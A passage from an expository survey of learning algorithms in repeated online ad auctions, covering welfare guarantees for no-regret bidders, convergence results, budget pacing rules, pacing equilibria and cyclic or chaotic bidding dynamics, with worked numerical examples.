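Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, show how to bound the waste without working out what the equilibria look like. Suppose a slot is worth $6 to one advertiser and less to the others, and nobody has static regret after many first-price auctions. The argument has four steps:

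1. The $6 advertiser could have bid $3 every time. If the price in an auction was below $3, that bid would have won and earned $3. If the price was $3 or more, the advertiser would have earned at least nothing. In both cases it would have earned at least $3 minus the price.
2. Since it has no regret, its actual average profit is at least $3 minus the average price.
3. Every other advertiser earned at least 0 on average, because it could have bid 0 throughout.
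4. The total value is the sum of the advertisers' profits and the price paid to the seller. When these are added up, the price cancels out, and at least $3 remains.

The slot therefore produces at least half of its best possible value, whichever no-regret algorithms the advertisers use.

Replacing the $3 alternative bid with a random one improves the result to 1 − 1/e, or 63%. The advertiser considers a random bid between $0 and $3.79, with a probability density of 1/(6 − b) at each bid b. Winning with a bid of b earns 6 − b, so every bid level above the price contributes equally to the expected profit, which is at least $3.79 minus the price. The rest of the argument is unchanged, and $3.79 is 63% of $6.

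Roughgarden and colleagues call an auction smooth if an argument of this kind works for it. Each bidder must have an alternative bid for which, whatever everyone actually bids,

(sum of profits from the alternative bids) ≥ λ × (best possible total value) − μ × (seller's revenue),

where λ and μ are constants and μ is at least 1. Average welfare under no-regret learning is then at least λ/μ of the best possible. For a first-price auction, λ is 0.63 and μ is 1. The alternative must not depend on what rivals bid in a particular round, because a player with no regret has only matched fixed bids and random mixtures of them, not bids that react to each rival bid in advance.

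The 63% guarantee also covers advertisers who bid in many separate first-price auctions at once, as long as no slot is worth more in combination with another. No higher guarantee is possible in that case. For example, two advertisers might each want one of two slots, with either slot worth $1 to each of them. In one equilibrium, each picks a slot at random and bids only on that one. Half the time they pick the same slot and the other goes unsold, so the slots produce $1.50 of value on average out of a possible $2. With many advertisers and equally many slots, the share of slots sold falls towards 63%. The loss comes from poor coordination, since each advertiser is already bidding as well as it can.

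Search advertising uses the generalised second-price auction, a version of the second-price auction. In *Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions*, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2012) prove three lower bounds on its welfare. If values are fixed and bidders settle on a Nash equilibrium without randomising, welfare is at least 78% of the best possible, and in one example with three advertisers it is only 79%. If bidders have fixed values and learn without regret, the bound is 43%. If values and the platform's quality scores are uncertain, it is 34%. None of these bounds depends on the number of advertisers. Caragiannis and colleagues also find that ranking ads by bid alone, as Yahoo once did, can lose far more welfare, in proportion to the range of quality scores.

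These guarantees are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. They also don't determine how the seller and the bidders divide the value. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example of how much this can matter. Two advertisers each value a slot at $1 in a first-price auction. Their bids always match, and are $0, $0.46, $0.64 and $0.73 a quarter of the time each. Each advertiser wins half of these ties, and so earns about $0.27 per auction. Neither could have earned more with a constant bid. For example, a constant $0.47 would have won half the auctions at a profit of $0.53, or about $0.27 per auction, and a constant $0.74 would have won every auction at a profit of $0.26.

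Neither advertiser has static regret, and the pattern is efficient because both value the slot equally. But the seller collects an average of $0.46, compared with about $1 in the Nash equilibrium. Low swap regret would rule out this pattern, because whenever an advertiser bid $0, its rival did too, so it would have gained by replacing every $0 bid with a one-cent bid. Kolumbus and Nisan note that in every correlated equilibrium of a first-price auction for one item, the bidder with the highest value wins and pays about the second-highest value.

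### When learning bidders settle down

For any coarse correlated equilibrium, including the one above, some pair of no-regret algorithms can produce it, so knowing only that bidders use no-regret algorithms is not enough to predict what they will pay. Researchers get sharper predictions by studying particular families of algorithms. Most of this work covers mean-based learners, which rarely play an action whose average past payoff is clearly worse than another's. Exponential weights is one example.

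Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two mean-based bidders with fixed values converge to a stable pattern in a first-price auction, the one with the higher value wins almost every time and pays close to the other's value. The four-bid pattern shows why lower prices do not last. A bid of $0.01 does better than a bid of $0 when the rival bids $0, and at least as well against the rival's other three bids, so a mean-based learner stops bidding $0. Once both advertisers have stopped, the lowest bid is $0.46, and $0.47 beats it for the same reason. The lowest bid keeps rising until it is close to the value of the slot.

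This theorem assumes that play converges. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (2021), by Deng, Hu, Lin and Zheng, works out when it does. The answer depends on how many bidders share the highest value:

| Bidders with the highest value | Share of rounds spent in a Nash equilibrium | Odds with which each player bids |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | approaches 100% | settle at a Nash equilibrium |
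| Two | approaches 100% | may never settle |
| One | may not approach 100% | may never settle |

The last case matters most for advertising, where two firms rarely value a slot identically. In a Nash equilibrium with a single highest bidder, the loser must keep bidding close to its own value, or the winner would lower its bid. But the loser earns nothing whatever it bids, so it has little reason to keep its bid that high. The result covers the family of mean-based algorithms as a whole, and individual algorithms may still do better. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations, exponential weights converged when the values were 1 and 0.5 and, very slowly, when both were 1. They conjecture that it always converges.

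Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions*, study bidders whose values change from auction to auction, drawn from a distribution they do not know. They prove that the bids of mean-based learners converge, not just the averages of those bids, but the proof requires a long opening phase in which everyone bids at random. In their experiments, deep Q-learning, which uses neural networks, behaved similarly.

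With that opening phase, bidders in second-price auctions learn to bid their true values. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that without it, two bidders using exponential weights never fully learn to do so. Suppose the values are 1 and 0.5. At first, both bid across the whole range, and the low-value bidder sometimes wins. The high-value bidder soon learns to bid above 0.5 every time. From then on, the low-value bidder earns nothing from any bid, so its weights stop changing and its bids stay spread between 0 and 0.5. The winner pays those bids, which average about 0.27 in simulations.

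The high-value bidder always wins, so the auction is efficient, but the seller gets about half of what second-price theory predicts. In a first-price auction with the same two bidders and the same algorithm, the seller would collect about 0.5. Kolumbus and Nisan expect the loss to be smaller in real markets, where many advertisers compete and their values vary, but they say it is far from clear that it would be small. Because prices are low, an advertiser can also sometimes gain by reporting an inflated value to its own bidding software.

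With two slots, bids may never settle even in a first-price auction. Suppose the lower slot gets half as many clicks as the top one, two advertisers each value the top slot at 1, and each pays its own bid per click. If its rival bids x, an advertiser earns about 1 − x by bidding slightly more, or 0.5 by bidding 0 and taking the lower slot. It therefore does better to outbid the rival until x reaches 0.5, and then to drop to 0. In simulations with exponential weights, the two bids rise almost in step from 0 to about 0.5, collapse, and start to rise again. Each advertiser earns about 0.52 per auction, compared with 0.50 in the Nash equilibrium, and the seller gets 31% of the total value instead of 33%.

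### When bidders come and go

Advertisers enter and leave real markets all the time. In *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population*, Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) study a market in which every player leaves after each round with a small probability p, and so stays for 1/p rounds on average. Each player who leaves is replaced by a new one, who may have any values, even ones chosen to do the most damage. The paper examines how large p can be before the efficiency guarantees break down.

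Changes in the population weaken the proof partly because low static regret is a weak guarantee when rivals change. Lykouris and colleagues therefore assume that every bidder has low regret over every long stretch of rounds, which they call low adaptive regret. Exponential weights can achieve this if modified to rely less on the distant past.

The other problem is that the half-value argument compares each bidder with the slot it would get in the best allocation, and that allocation can change completely when one player changes. Suppose advertiser 1 can use slot 1 or 2, advertiser 2 can use slot 2 or 3, and so on, and each holds the lower-numbered of its two slots. If a newcomer can use only slot 1, the best allocation moves every advertiser to its higher-numbered slot. No bidder could learn to match an assignment that changes so often.

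Lykouris and colleagues avoid this by comparing bidders with an allocation that is somewhat worse but changes little. This allocation fills slots greedily, highest values first, and rounds values into bands so that small differences do not displace anyone. In the example, the greedy rule can leave everyone in place and turn the newcomer away. A greedy allocation achieves at least half of the best possible value, before a small loss from rounding. The half-value argument then guarantees half of that, or about a quarter of the best.

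The exact condition, for advertisers who each want one slot and bid in first-price auctions, is that welfare is at least 1/(4(1 + 3ε)) of the best possible if

p ≤ C × ρ² × ε² / ln(N × T).

Here ε, which is at most 1/3, sets the trade-off between the guarantee and the turnover. The ratio ρ is the smallest value an advertiser has for a slot it wants, as a share of the largest possible value. Each bidder has N strategies, T is the number of rounds, and C depends only on ε, ρ and the quality of the learning algorithm. The total value available per round must also be at least ρ for each slot.

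The number of advertisers does not appear in the condition. In an earlier type of argument, everyone restarts their learning whenever someone joins or leaves. That argument works only if p shrinks in proportion as the number of advertisers grows, so that nobody joins or leaves in most rounds. Under the new condition, some advertisers in a large market can join or leave in every round.

The constants make the condition much stricter than this suggests. Suppose there are 100 slots, bids in steps of 0.01, a billion rounds, and the largest ε and learning constant that the proof allows. If the smallest value is half the largest, advertisers must stay for about 1.8 million auctions on average. In a market of 10 million advertisers, that allows five or six to leave in every round. If the smallest value is a tenth of the largest, they must stay for nearly 150 million auctions. In both cases the guarantee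 is only an eighth of the best possible value, and bringing it closer to a quarter requires even lower turnover. As with the regret bounds for a single bidder, the proof is more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting outcomes.

The guarantee is stronger in large markets that sell many copies of each item. Welfare can come close to half of the best possible there, and p has to shrink only with a power of the logarithm of the number of players. The proof uses differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics that barely depend on any one person's data. When one player is replaced, an allocation computed with these methods barely changes for everyone else, and the proof relies on this stability.

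### When payoffs drift

Demand, costs or the value of a click may change even when the players stay the same. Crippa and colleagues extend their guarantee for dynamic regret to markets that change at certain dates and stay fixed in between. A player with low dynamic regret earns on average at least as much as a benchmark that knows those dates and how often the player's rivals chose each action in each fixed period. This holds if the benchmark may switch actions at least as often as the market changes, and if the number of changes grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

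That guarantee concerns each player's own profit. A harder question is whether joint play follows the equilibrium as it moves. Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and others (2022), cited by Crippa and colleagues, study when players can track a moving Nash equilibrium if all of them use mirror descent, a family of algorithms that includes exponential weights.

### Stronger learners, same possible outcomes

Low dynamic regret is a much stronger requirement than low static regret, but Crippa and colleagues prove that it does not reduce the possible long-run patterns of play in a market of learners if the number of switches allowed to the benchmark grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The possible patterns are still all the coarse correlated equilibria of the stage game. This remains true if each player faces a benchmark with a different number of switches.

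One half of the proof is immediate. A benchmark that may switch can also choose not to, so low dynamic regret implies low static regret, and joint play must approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. The other half has to show that players with low dynamic regret can reach every such equilibrium. Crippa and colleagues do this by constructing the players' algorithms, each of which has three parts:

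1. A fixed schedule that repeats the actions of the target pattern in the right proportions.
2. A test that compares the player's profit in each round with what it should be if everyone else is following the schedule.
3. An ordinary algorithm with low dynamic regret, which takes over for good if the test ever fails.

Their two-price market shows how this works. In one of its equilibria, both sellers charge 4 a third of the time and 2 otherwise, independently of each other. They can reproduce this pattern with a cycle of nine periods:

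| Periods in the cycle | Seller 1 charges | Seller 2 charges | Seller 1 earns per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Seller 1 earns 72 per cycle, or 8 per period. Charging 2 or 4 throughout would also have earned 72. A benchmark that followed every move of the rival would earn 78 per cycle, but only by switching prices during each cycle. With 1,000 switches over a million periods, it can beat the schedule in at most 1,000 cycles, by at most 6 each time, which averages at most 0.006 per period. This gain shrinks towards zero if the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of periods. The earlier example, in which the rival charged 4 for a third of the time and then 2, was different because one well-timed switch raised earnings for the rest of the game.

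A seller in this market can run the test using only its own profit, because each pair of prices gives it a different profit. The seller therefore detects any departure from the schedule at once. If the rival departs, the third part of the algorithm limits the seller's dynamic regret from then on, and the few rounds before the switch do not affect the long-run average. So each seller's guarantee holds in full against any rival, even though the seller follows a fixed schedule for the whole game if nobody deviates.

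The price of anarchy is therefore also the same for static and dynamic regret. In the two-price market, the worst pattern for the sellers is to charge 2 forever, which earns them 14 per period between them, compared with 24 if they both charge 4, a ratio of 1.71. Crippa and colleagues measure welfare by the players' payoffs, so this calculation leaves out the customers, who pay the least under the sellers' worst pattern. The efficiency bounds for auctions do include the seller's revenue, and those that are the best possible for static regret remain so for dynamic regret. A platform that provides bidding or pricing software could therefore protect its users better against changing rivals without worsening the worst case for total welfare.

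The construction also shows that learning guarantees do not rule out coordination. Both sellers can charge 4 forever, watch their own profits for signs of undercutting, and still satisfy a strict test of individual learning. However, some high prices fail the test. Sellers who stay at the monopoly price in the logit market have large static regret, which puts that pattern outside the set.

The theorem shows which patterns are possible, but not which ones independent algorithms tend to reach. The schedules only work if all players start with matching plans, and a single error makes everyone abandon them. Crippa and colleagues suggest adding noise to the payoffs so that players can't detect deviations perfectly. They leave open which patterns would survive. They also conjecture that the result extends to every benchmark that depends only on the rivals' actions. This would not include swap regret,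 whose benchmark also depends on the player's own past actions, and which does narrow the possible patterns to correlated equilibria.

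## Proofs and counterexamples for bidders with budgets

Most advertisers have a budget, so money they spend in one auction is unavailable for later ones. This links auctions that the proofs so far have treated as separate decisions, and it considerably weakens the guarantees. Even a single bidder is no longer guaranteed vanishing regret against arbitrary rivals. In some markets where many budgeted bidders learn at once, no practical method gives all of them low regret.

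### How pacing works

Advertisers usually leave budgeting to software that scales all their bids by one factor, the pacing multiplier. LinkedIn and X combine this with repeated second-price auctions, according to Afiouni and Kroer (2026), in *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets*. The version that theorists study most comes from Balseiro and Gur (2019), in *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets*. In each auction, the software computes

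bid = value ÷ (1 + μ)

new μ = old μ + ε × (amount paid − ρ).

Here ρ is the budget divided by the number of auctions, and ε is a learning rate. The pacing multiplier is 1/(1 + μ). The software starts with μ = 0, which means bidding the full value, and keeps μ between 0 and a fixed maximum.

Suppose an advertiser has $10,000 for 10,000 second-price auctions, so that ρ is $1, and uses ε = 0.1. Its first three auctions might go like this:

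| Auction | μ before | Value | Bid | Highest rival bid | Pays | μ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $6 | $6.00 | $4 | $4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | $5 | $3.85 | $4 | $0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | $6 | $5.00 | $3 | $3 | 0.4 |

In auction 2 the advertiser passes up a slot worth $5 that it could have had for $4. That would be a mistake without a budget, but an advertiser with a budget may get more value by spending the $4 elsewhere, as in auction 3, where $3 buys a slot worth $6.

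The advertiser has now paid $7, which is $4 over its target, and μ is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. As long as μ stays between its limits, it equals 0.1 times the total overspending in dollars. This also limits how early the advertiser can run out of money. If no slot is worth more than $6, the advertiser never bids more than $1 at μ = 5 and cannot overspend any further. Overspending can therefore reach at most about $50 plus the cost of one slot, so the money cannot run out more than 56 auctions before the end, whatever the rivals do. With ε = 0.01, the software reacts more slowly and the limit rises to 506 auctions.

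The advertiser needs to see only its own values and payments to follow this rule. It learns about its rivals only through what it pays.

### Why one multiplier is enough

The rule follows from the advertiser's own profit problem. Looking back over a campaign of second-price auctions, the advertiser would like to have won the set of slots with the highest total of value minus price, among all the sets it could afford. Now replace the budget limit with a charge of μ on every dollar spent. A slot is then worth winning if

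value − price − μ × price > 0, or price < value ÷ (1 + μ).

In a second-price auction, a bid of value/(1 + μ) wins exactly the slots whose value is more than 1 + μ times their price. With the right μ, the advertiser buys the slots with the most value per dollar and stops when the money runs out, so it needs no separate plan for each auction. Economists call μ the shadow price of the budget, which is the extra profit that one more dollar of budget would bring.

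If the advertiser in the table had only $7 for those three auctions, any μ between 0.25 and 0.5 would lead it to win the slots in auctions 1 and 3, which return $1.50 and $2.00 per dollar, and skip the one in auction 2, which returns $1.25. It would then earn $5, the most it could earn with $7.

To find the right μ, mathematicians turn to the dual of the budget problem, which asks for the charge that minimises

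D(μ) = sum over all auctions of [ ρ × μ + max(0, value − (1 + μ) × price) ].

For every μ, D(μ) is at least as large as the best profit the budget allows, and the minimum of D exceeds that profit by no more than the value of one slot. In the three-auction example, D(0.3) = 2.1 + 0.8 + 0 + 2.1 = 5, which is exactly the best profit. Each auction adds ρ minus the amount paid to the slope of D. The pacing rule therefore moves μ toward the minimum of D by lowering it when spending is below target and raising it when spending is above, in proportion to the gap.

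The argument depends on the second-price format. In a first-price auction the bid also sets the price, and the best strategy is no longer a single multiplier, as *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) points out. Advertisers still use pacing there because it is simple, and researchers compare it with the best multiplier rather than the best possible strategy.

### Spend or save

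Balseiro and Gur analysed a single pacing bidder against two kinds of competition. If values and rival bids come from a fixed distribution, the bidder's regret grows as the square root of the number of auctions, and no algorithm can improve on that rate. If rival bids are arbitrary, the bidder is guaranteed only a fixed share of the best possible profit, and no algorithm can guarantee a larger share in the long run.

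The reason is that the bidder has to decide whether to spend before it knows what will come later. Suppose an advertiser has $500 for 1,000 auctions and the highest rival bid is always $1. Each of the first 500 slots is worth $2. The last 500 will be worth either $0.50 each or $4 each, and the advertiser cannot tell which. Say it buys S slots in the first half:

| Later slots are worth | Best profit in hindsight | Advertiser's profit | Regret |
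|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 500 | S | 500 − S |
| $4 | 1,500 | S + 3 × (500 − S) | 2S |

One of the two regrets is at least $333, whatever S is. Choosing S at random does not help, because the same calculation applies to the average of S. If the campaign and the budget are both a thousand times larger, the regret is also a thousand times larger, so the advertiser loses a third of a dollar per auction however long it learns. Researchers call this the spend-or-save dilemma.

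An advertiser that always bids its full value wins the first 500 slots and none of the $0.50 ones. One that always bids 40% of its value offers $0.80 and then $1.60, so it wins only the $4 slots. A single fixed multiplier therefore earns the best profit in each case, and the market changes only once, so the benchmark is modest. Without a budget, exponential weights keeps regret against the best fixed action low for any sequence of payoffs.

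The advertiser can still guarantee itself 60% of the most it could have earned. If it buys 300 of the first 500 slots, it earns 300 out of a possible 500 in one case and 900 out of a possible 1,500 in the other.

### Benchmarks that avoid the dilemma

Since no bidder can match the best fixed multiplier in every market, researchers have looked for weaker benchmarks that a bidder can match. *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) compares the bidder with a "perfect pacing" sequence, which sets μ in each auction so that expected spending is exactly ρ, or bids the full value if that would cost less. In the example, the sequence spends $0.50 per auction in the first half and buys 250 slots. If the later slots are worth $4, it buys 250 of those too and earns $1,000, while the best fixed multiplier earns $1,500. If they are worth $0.50, it earns $250 instead of $500.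 A bidder can match this benchmark because the sequence does not shift spending between auctions.

Pacing achieves regret against this benchmark of the order of

√(P + 1) × T^(3/4),

where P is the total distance that the perfect μ moves over the campaign. In the example with $4 slots, a bid of about $1 corresponds to μ = 1 in the first half and μ = 3 in the second, so P is 2. Over a million auctions the formula gives about 55,000, or five cents per auction, if the constant is near 1. Rival bids may react to the bidder's past behaviour, but its expected spending has to change smoothly with its multiplier. The guarantee becomes empty if P grows as fast as √T, or as fast as T for a bidder that knows P in advance and sets ε accordingly.

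Later benchmarks allow some freedom in timing. Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning*, trace the line of work. Stradi and colleagues (2025) fix a spending plan and compare the learner with strategies that keep to it in every round. Braverman and other colleagues (2025) allow strategies whose spending over time is close to a common pattern, by a measure that adds up the gaps in cumulative spending over all rounds. The 2026 paper uses only the largest gap, D, which is the furthest that a strategy's total spending ever gets ahead of the schedule or behind it. With F strategies to compare against, and full information about what each would have earned, regret is at most of the order of

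(D + √T) × √(ln F),

and no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. The proof requires that no purchase return more than some fixed multiple of its cost.

Two bidding plans that take turns spending over a million auctions, each for 1,000 auctions at a time, never get far from an even schedule. Leaving aside constants and the number of plans, the 2025 measure gives a regret bound of about 32,000 and the new one gives 2,000. In the spend-or-save example, one plan has spent $500 by the halfway point and the other has spent nothing. Any schedule is then at least $250 away from one of them, so D grows in proportion to T and the bound guarantees nothing, which is unavoidable in this example.

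### Pacing equilibrium

When every bidder paces, each one's spending depends on the others' multipliers. A pacing equilibrium is a set of multipliers that no bidder has reason to change. The highest scaled bid wins each slot, ties are split in some proportion, no bidder exceeds its budget, and any bidder with money left over bids its full value. In second-price auctions, under standard assumptions, a pacing equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium among the budgeted bidders, because each bidder's best response is to scale all its values by one multiplier.

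A market can have several. Suppose a site sells equal numbers of two kinds of slot, and two advertisers each have a budget of $5 per pair of slots, one of each kind. An A slot is worth $10 to advertiser 1 and $6 to advertiser 2, and a B slot is worth $6 to advertiser 1 and $10 to advertiser 2. The market has at least three pacing equilibria:

| Multipliers (1 and 2) | Payments per pair (1 and 2) | Profits per pair (1 and 2) |
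|---|---|---|
| 0.83 and 0.83 | $5.00 and $5.00 | $5.00 and $5.00 |
| 1 and 0.6 | $4.60 and $5.00 | $6.40 and $3.33 |
| 0.6 and 1 | $5.00 and $4.60 | $3.33 and $6.40 |

In the middle row, both advertisers bid $6 for B slots, and advertiser 2 wins five sixths of them. Advertiser 1 bids its full value and does well, because advertiser 2 can no longer afford to push up the price of A slots.

The equal outcome is also unstable. If advertiser 1 bids slightly more, advertiser 2 pays more for its B slots and has to cut its multiplier. That makes A slots cheaper for advertiser 1, which then has money to spare and raises its bids again. The process ends in the middle row of the table.

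Finding any equilibrium in a large second-price market is hard. In *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms*, Afiouni and Kroer (2026) cite proofs that the problem is PPAD-hard, even for rough approximations, which makes it at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game. Equilibria are much easier to find in first-price auctions. Afiouni and Kroer report that the first-price pacing equilibrium is essentially unique and that a standard optimisation program finds it quickly. Caragiannis, Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026) prove in *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* that this equilibrium also earns the seller at least half of the highest possible revenue.

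No efficient procedure can find second-price equilibria in general, so pacing cannot always settle at one. Balseiro and Gur prove that pacing does converge to an equilibrium if each bidder's expected spending responds strongly enough to the bidders' multipliers, a condition that fails in many markets. They also show that in large markets with many auctions, even a bidder that knows everything about the market gains almost nothing by abandoning pacing while the others continue with it.

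Afiouni and Kroer's paper on convergence gives a condition that is easier to interpret. If every bidder's own multiplier affects its spending more than its rivals' multipliers do, the equilibrium is unique and pacing converges to it. Suppose an advertiser spends $100 and its rivals all raise their bids by 1%. The slots it keeps cost $1 more in total, but it loses some narrowly won slots on which it had been spending, say, $0.70, so its spending rises by $0.30. If it instead raised its own bids by 1%, it would win some close contests and spend about $0.70 more, so it meets the condition.

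With a single rival setting the prices, the condition holds when narrowly lost slots offset more than half of the price increase. It fails when an advertiser wins by a wide margin, because the advertiser then pays the full $1 more when rivals raise their bids, while a small change in its own multiplier does not change its spending. This happens to both advertisers in the equal outcome above, where each wins with a bid of $8.33 against $5. Afiouni and Kroer show that convergence is guaranteed when advertisers' values vary according to a logit model and every type of slot has enough comparable rivals. A large total number of bidders is not enough. In first-price auctions, the condition always holds.

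### Half of the best liquid welfare

Gaitonde and colleagues prove a guarantee that does not require bidders to settle down at all. They measure efficiency by liquid welfare, which counts the value each advertiser receives but only up to its budget. An advertiser with a $5 budget that wins slots worth $8 counts for $5, the most it could have paid for them. If all bidders use the pacing rule, liquid welfare is on average at least half of the best possible, apart from an error that becomes negligible over many auctions. The argument resembles the half-value proof for auctions without budgets:

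1. An advertiser that wins slots worth at least its budget already counts for as much as it can.
2. Any other advertiser has some stretches of auctions in which μ is above 0. Over such a stretch μ rises from 0 and falls back again, so overspending and underspending cancel and the advertiser spends about ρ per auction. It never pays more than a slot is worth to it, so it also receives at least ρ in value per auction. No allocation could give it more than that on average, as far as liquid welfare counts.
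3. In the remaining auctions μ is 0 and the advertiser bids its full value. Either it wins the slot, or someone else pays at least that much for it.
4. Adding these up, liquid welfare is at least the best possible minus the seller's revenue. Revenue is itself no more than liquid welfare, because nobody pays more than its budget or more than its slots are worth. Liquid welfare is therefore at least half of the best possible.

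The result covers first-price, second-price and generalised second-price auctions. Advertisers' values within an auction may depend on each other in any way, but each auction's values must be drawn independently from the same distribution. The error grows with the number of bidders and with the square root of the number of auctions. With 10 advertisers, a million auctions and values of at most $1, the error is about $40,000 if the constant is near 1. In general, a share above half cannot be guaranteed, even at a pacing equilibrium in second-price auctions.

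The proof relies on the pacing rule itself, not only on low regret. Gaitonde and colleagues show by example that when bidders have budgets, low regret for each of them does not guarantee any fixed share of the best liquid welfare. Without budgets, low regret alone guaranteed 63% in first-price auctions. Fikioris and Tardos recover a guarantee of about 42% for first-price auctions with budgets, assuming every bidder does as well as it would with its best fixed multiplier. Because of the spend-or-save dilemma, no known algorithm can ensure that bidders do this well. With existing algorithms, the guarantee falls as budgets get tighter, from about 40% when the budget per auction is half of the largest value to less than 10% when it is a tenth.

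Many advertisers set a return target instead of a budget, or in addition to one. They ask the software to win as much value as it can while keeping total value at least, say, twice total spending. Such an advertiser may have reason to overpay for some slots. With a target of 1, an advertiser that gets a slot worth $10 for $4 can pay $12 for another slot worth $10, since it then has $20 of value for $16. Lucier and colleagues extend the half guarantee to bidders with both return targets and budgets, in single-slot auctions where the winner pays an amount between the two highest bids.

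Gaitonde and colleagues also simulated pacing with auction and campaign data from Microsoft's Bing. When all bidders used the rule at once, each one's regret against its best fixed multiplier grew more slowly than T to the power 0.6, so average regret vanished. They proved that one bidder's average regret vanishes if everyone else adjusts much more slowly, but left open whether this can happen for all bidders at the same time.

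### Why some bidder must have high regret

*Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (Yang, Kumar and Kroer, October 2026) shows that in some markets no efficient method can give every bidder low regret while keeping all of them within their budgets.

The proof begins with the profit an advertiser loses when its multiplier is unstable. Suppose every slot is worth $1 to the advertiser, the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $1, and the budget is 12.5 cents per auction. A constant bid of $0.50 wins half the slots at an average price of $0.25 and uses up the budget exactly. If the advertiser instead alternates between $0.30 and $0.64, it spends the same amount but wins only 47% of the slots, because it buys some that cost more than $0.50 and misses some that cost less. Its profit falls by 3 cents per auction, or 8%.

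Yang and colleagues turn this into a general bound:

regret ≥ (σ/2) × (sum over auctions of the squared distance of μ from its average) + μ* × (unspent budget) − (largest value of a slot).

The best μ in hindsight is μ*, and σ is the slowest rate at which the bidder's spending falls as μ rises. For the alternating advertiser, the bound is about 1 cent per auction, which is correct but not tight. The bound holds even if rivals' bids keep changing, because the best plan in hindsight still uses one cut-off for value per dollar for the whole campaign. A multiplier that keeps moving therefore always does worse than that plan if σ is above zero, which requires close contests at every level of bidding.

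The rest of the proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose some method gives every bidder low regret and keeps all of them within their budgets. By the bound, every multiplier must stay close to a constant, and bidders who hold back their bids must spend nearly all their money.
2. Those constants meet the conditions of a pacing equilibrium, at least approximately, and anyone with the auction records can extract them quickly.
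3. Finding an approximate pacing equilibrium is PPAD-hard. An efficient method with low regret for everyone would therefore solve problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution.

The known hardness results cover markets with a limited number of distinct slots, in which σ can be zero. Yang and colleagues make σ positive by adding a small share of slots with smoothly varying values, and prove that the problem remains hard.

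They prove that for any ε above 0 and any efficient method, there is a market with n bidders in which some bidder's expected regret or overspending exceeds T/(C × n^ε), where T is the number of auctions and C is a constant. Because ε can be tiny, this bound is close to a fixed share of T. With 1,000 bidders and ε = 0.01, n^ε is only 1.07. A second version covers bidders who maximise value subject to a return target.

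Several conditions limit what the theorem covers:

- The auctions are second-price. First-price pacing equilibria are easy to compute, so the argument does not carry over to them.
- Each bidder chooses its multiplier before it sees the value of the slot. The multipliers may come from one central system, so coordination by the platform does not get around the result.
- The number of auctions is polynomial in the number of bidders, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power such as n² or n⁵. With exponentially many auctions, the bidders could search for an equilibrium by brute force and then keep to it. For 1,000 bidders, 2ⁿ is a number with 302 digits, so no real market has time for this.
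- The result concerns the worst case. It establishes that bad markets exist and gives no estimate of how common they are.

The values in these markets come from one fixed distribution. In that setting, a single bidder facing stationary rivals has regret of only √T, so the difficulty comes entirely from the other bidders' learning.

### Cycles and chaos

A market need not be large for pacing to fail. Yang and colleagues simulate one with three advertisers, which they take from Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*. The site sells three kinds of slot in equal numbers, and each kind attracts two advertisers, one of whom values it about twice as much as the other:

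| Slot | Usual winner | Advertiser that sets the price |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 |

Suppose advertiser 1 raises its bids slightly. It already wins the A slots, so the main effect is on advertiser 2, which now pays more for B slots and has to lower its bids. C slots become cheaper, so advertiser 3 has money left and raises its bids. That makes A slots more expensive, and advertiser 1 has to lower its bids. This decrease then has the opposite effect at each step, which leads advertiser 1 to raise its bids again.

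When two advertisers set each other's prices, an increase in one's multiplier causes the other to respond in a way that raises it further, so the market moves to an extreme and stays there. With three advertisers, the responses push that multiplier back down, so the multipliers can cycle indefinitely.

Yang and colleagues simulated this market with budgets and with return targets. They tried a controller, common in industry, that adjusts bids continuously, and two versions of mirror descent in discrete auctions, one of which works like the pacing rule above. The multipliers kept cycling in every case, and each advertiser's regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions. Shrinking the learning rate in line with 1/√T, the usual remedy for a single learner, did not prevent this. The equilibrium in this market is not hard to find, since by symmetry all three advertisers can use the same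 multiplier. The simulation results apply only to the algorithms tested, while the theorem covers every efficient method but only in large markets.

*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that bidders with return targets can also behave chaotically, which is harder to predict than a cycle because a tiny difference in starting bids leads to an entirely different path. The paper proves that a suitable second-price market can imitate a wide class of physical systems as closely as desired, including Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for chaos. The main obstacle is that a higher bid by one advertiser normally pushes others' bids down, whereas imitating the circuit also requires some bids to push others up. The proof therefore adds an intermediary bidder whose multiplier falls when another bidder's rises. The multiplier of a third bidder, who competes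 with the intermediary, then moves in the same direction as the original bidder's.

If bidders adjust in discrete steps, two bidders and two items are enough to produce chaos. The multipliers can follow the logistic map, a textbook example of chaos in which each value x leads to r × x × (1 − x). With r = 4, starting points of 0.300 and 0.301 lead to 0.45 and 0.72 after eight steps. This result requires a large learning rate, which a platform could avoid. The construction based on Chua's circuit works without a large learning rate but requires a specially designed market. Neither result is evidence that live advertising markets are chaotic.

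### How the results fit together

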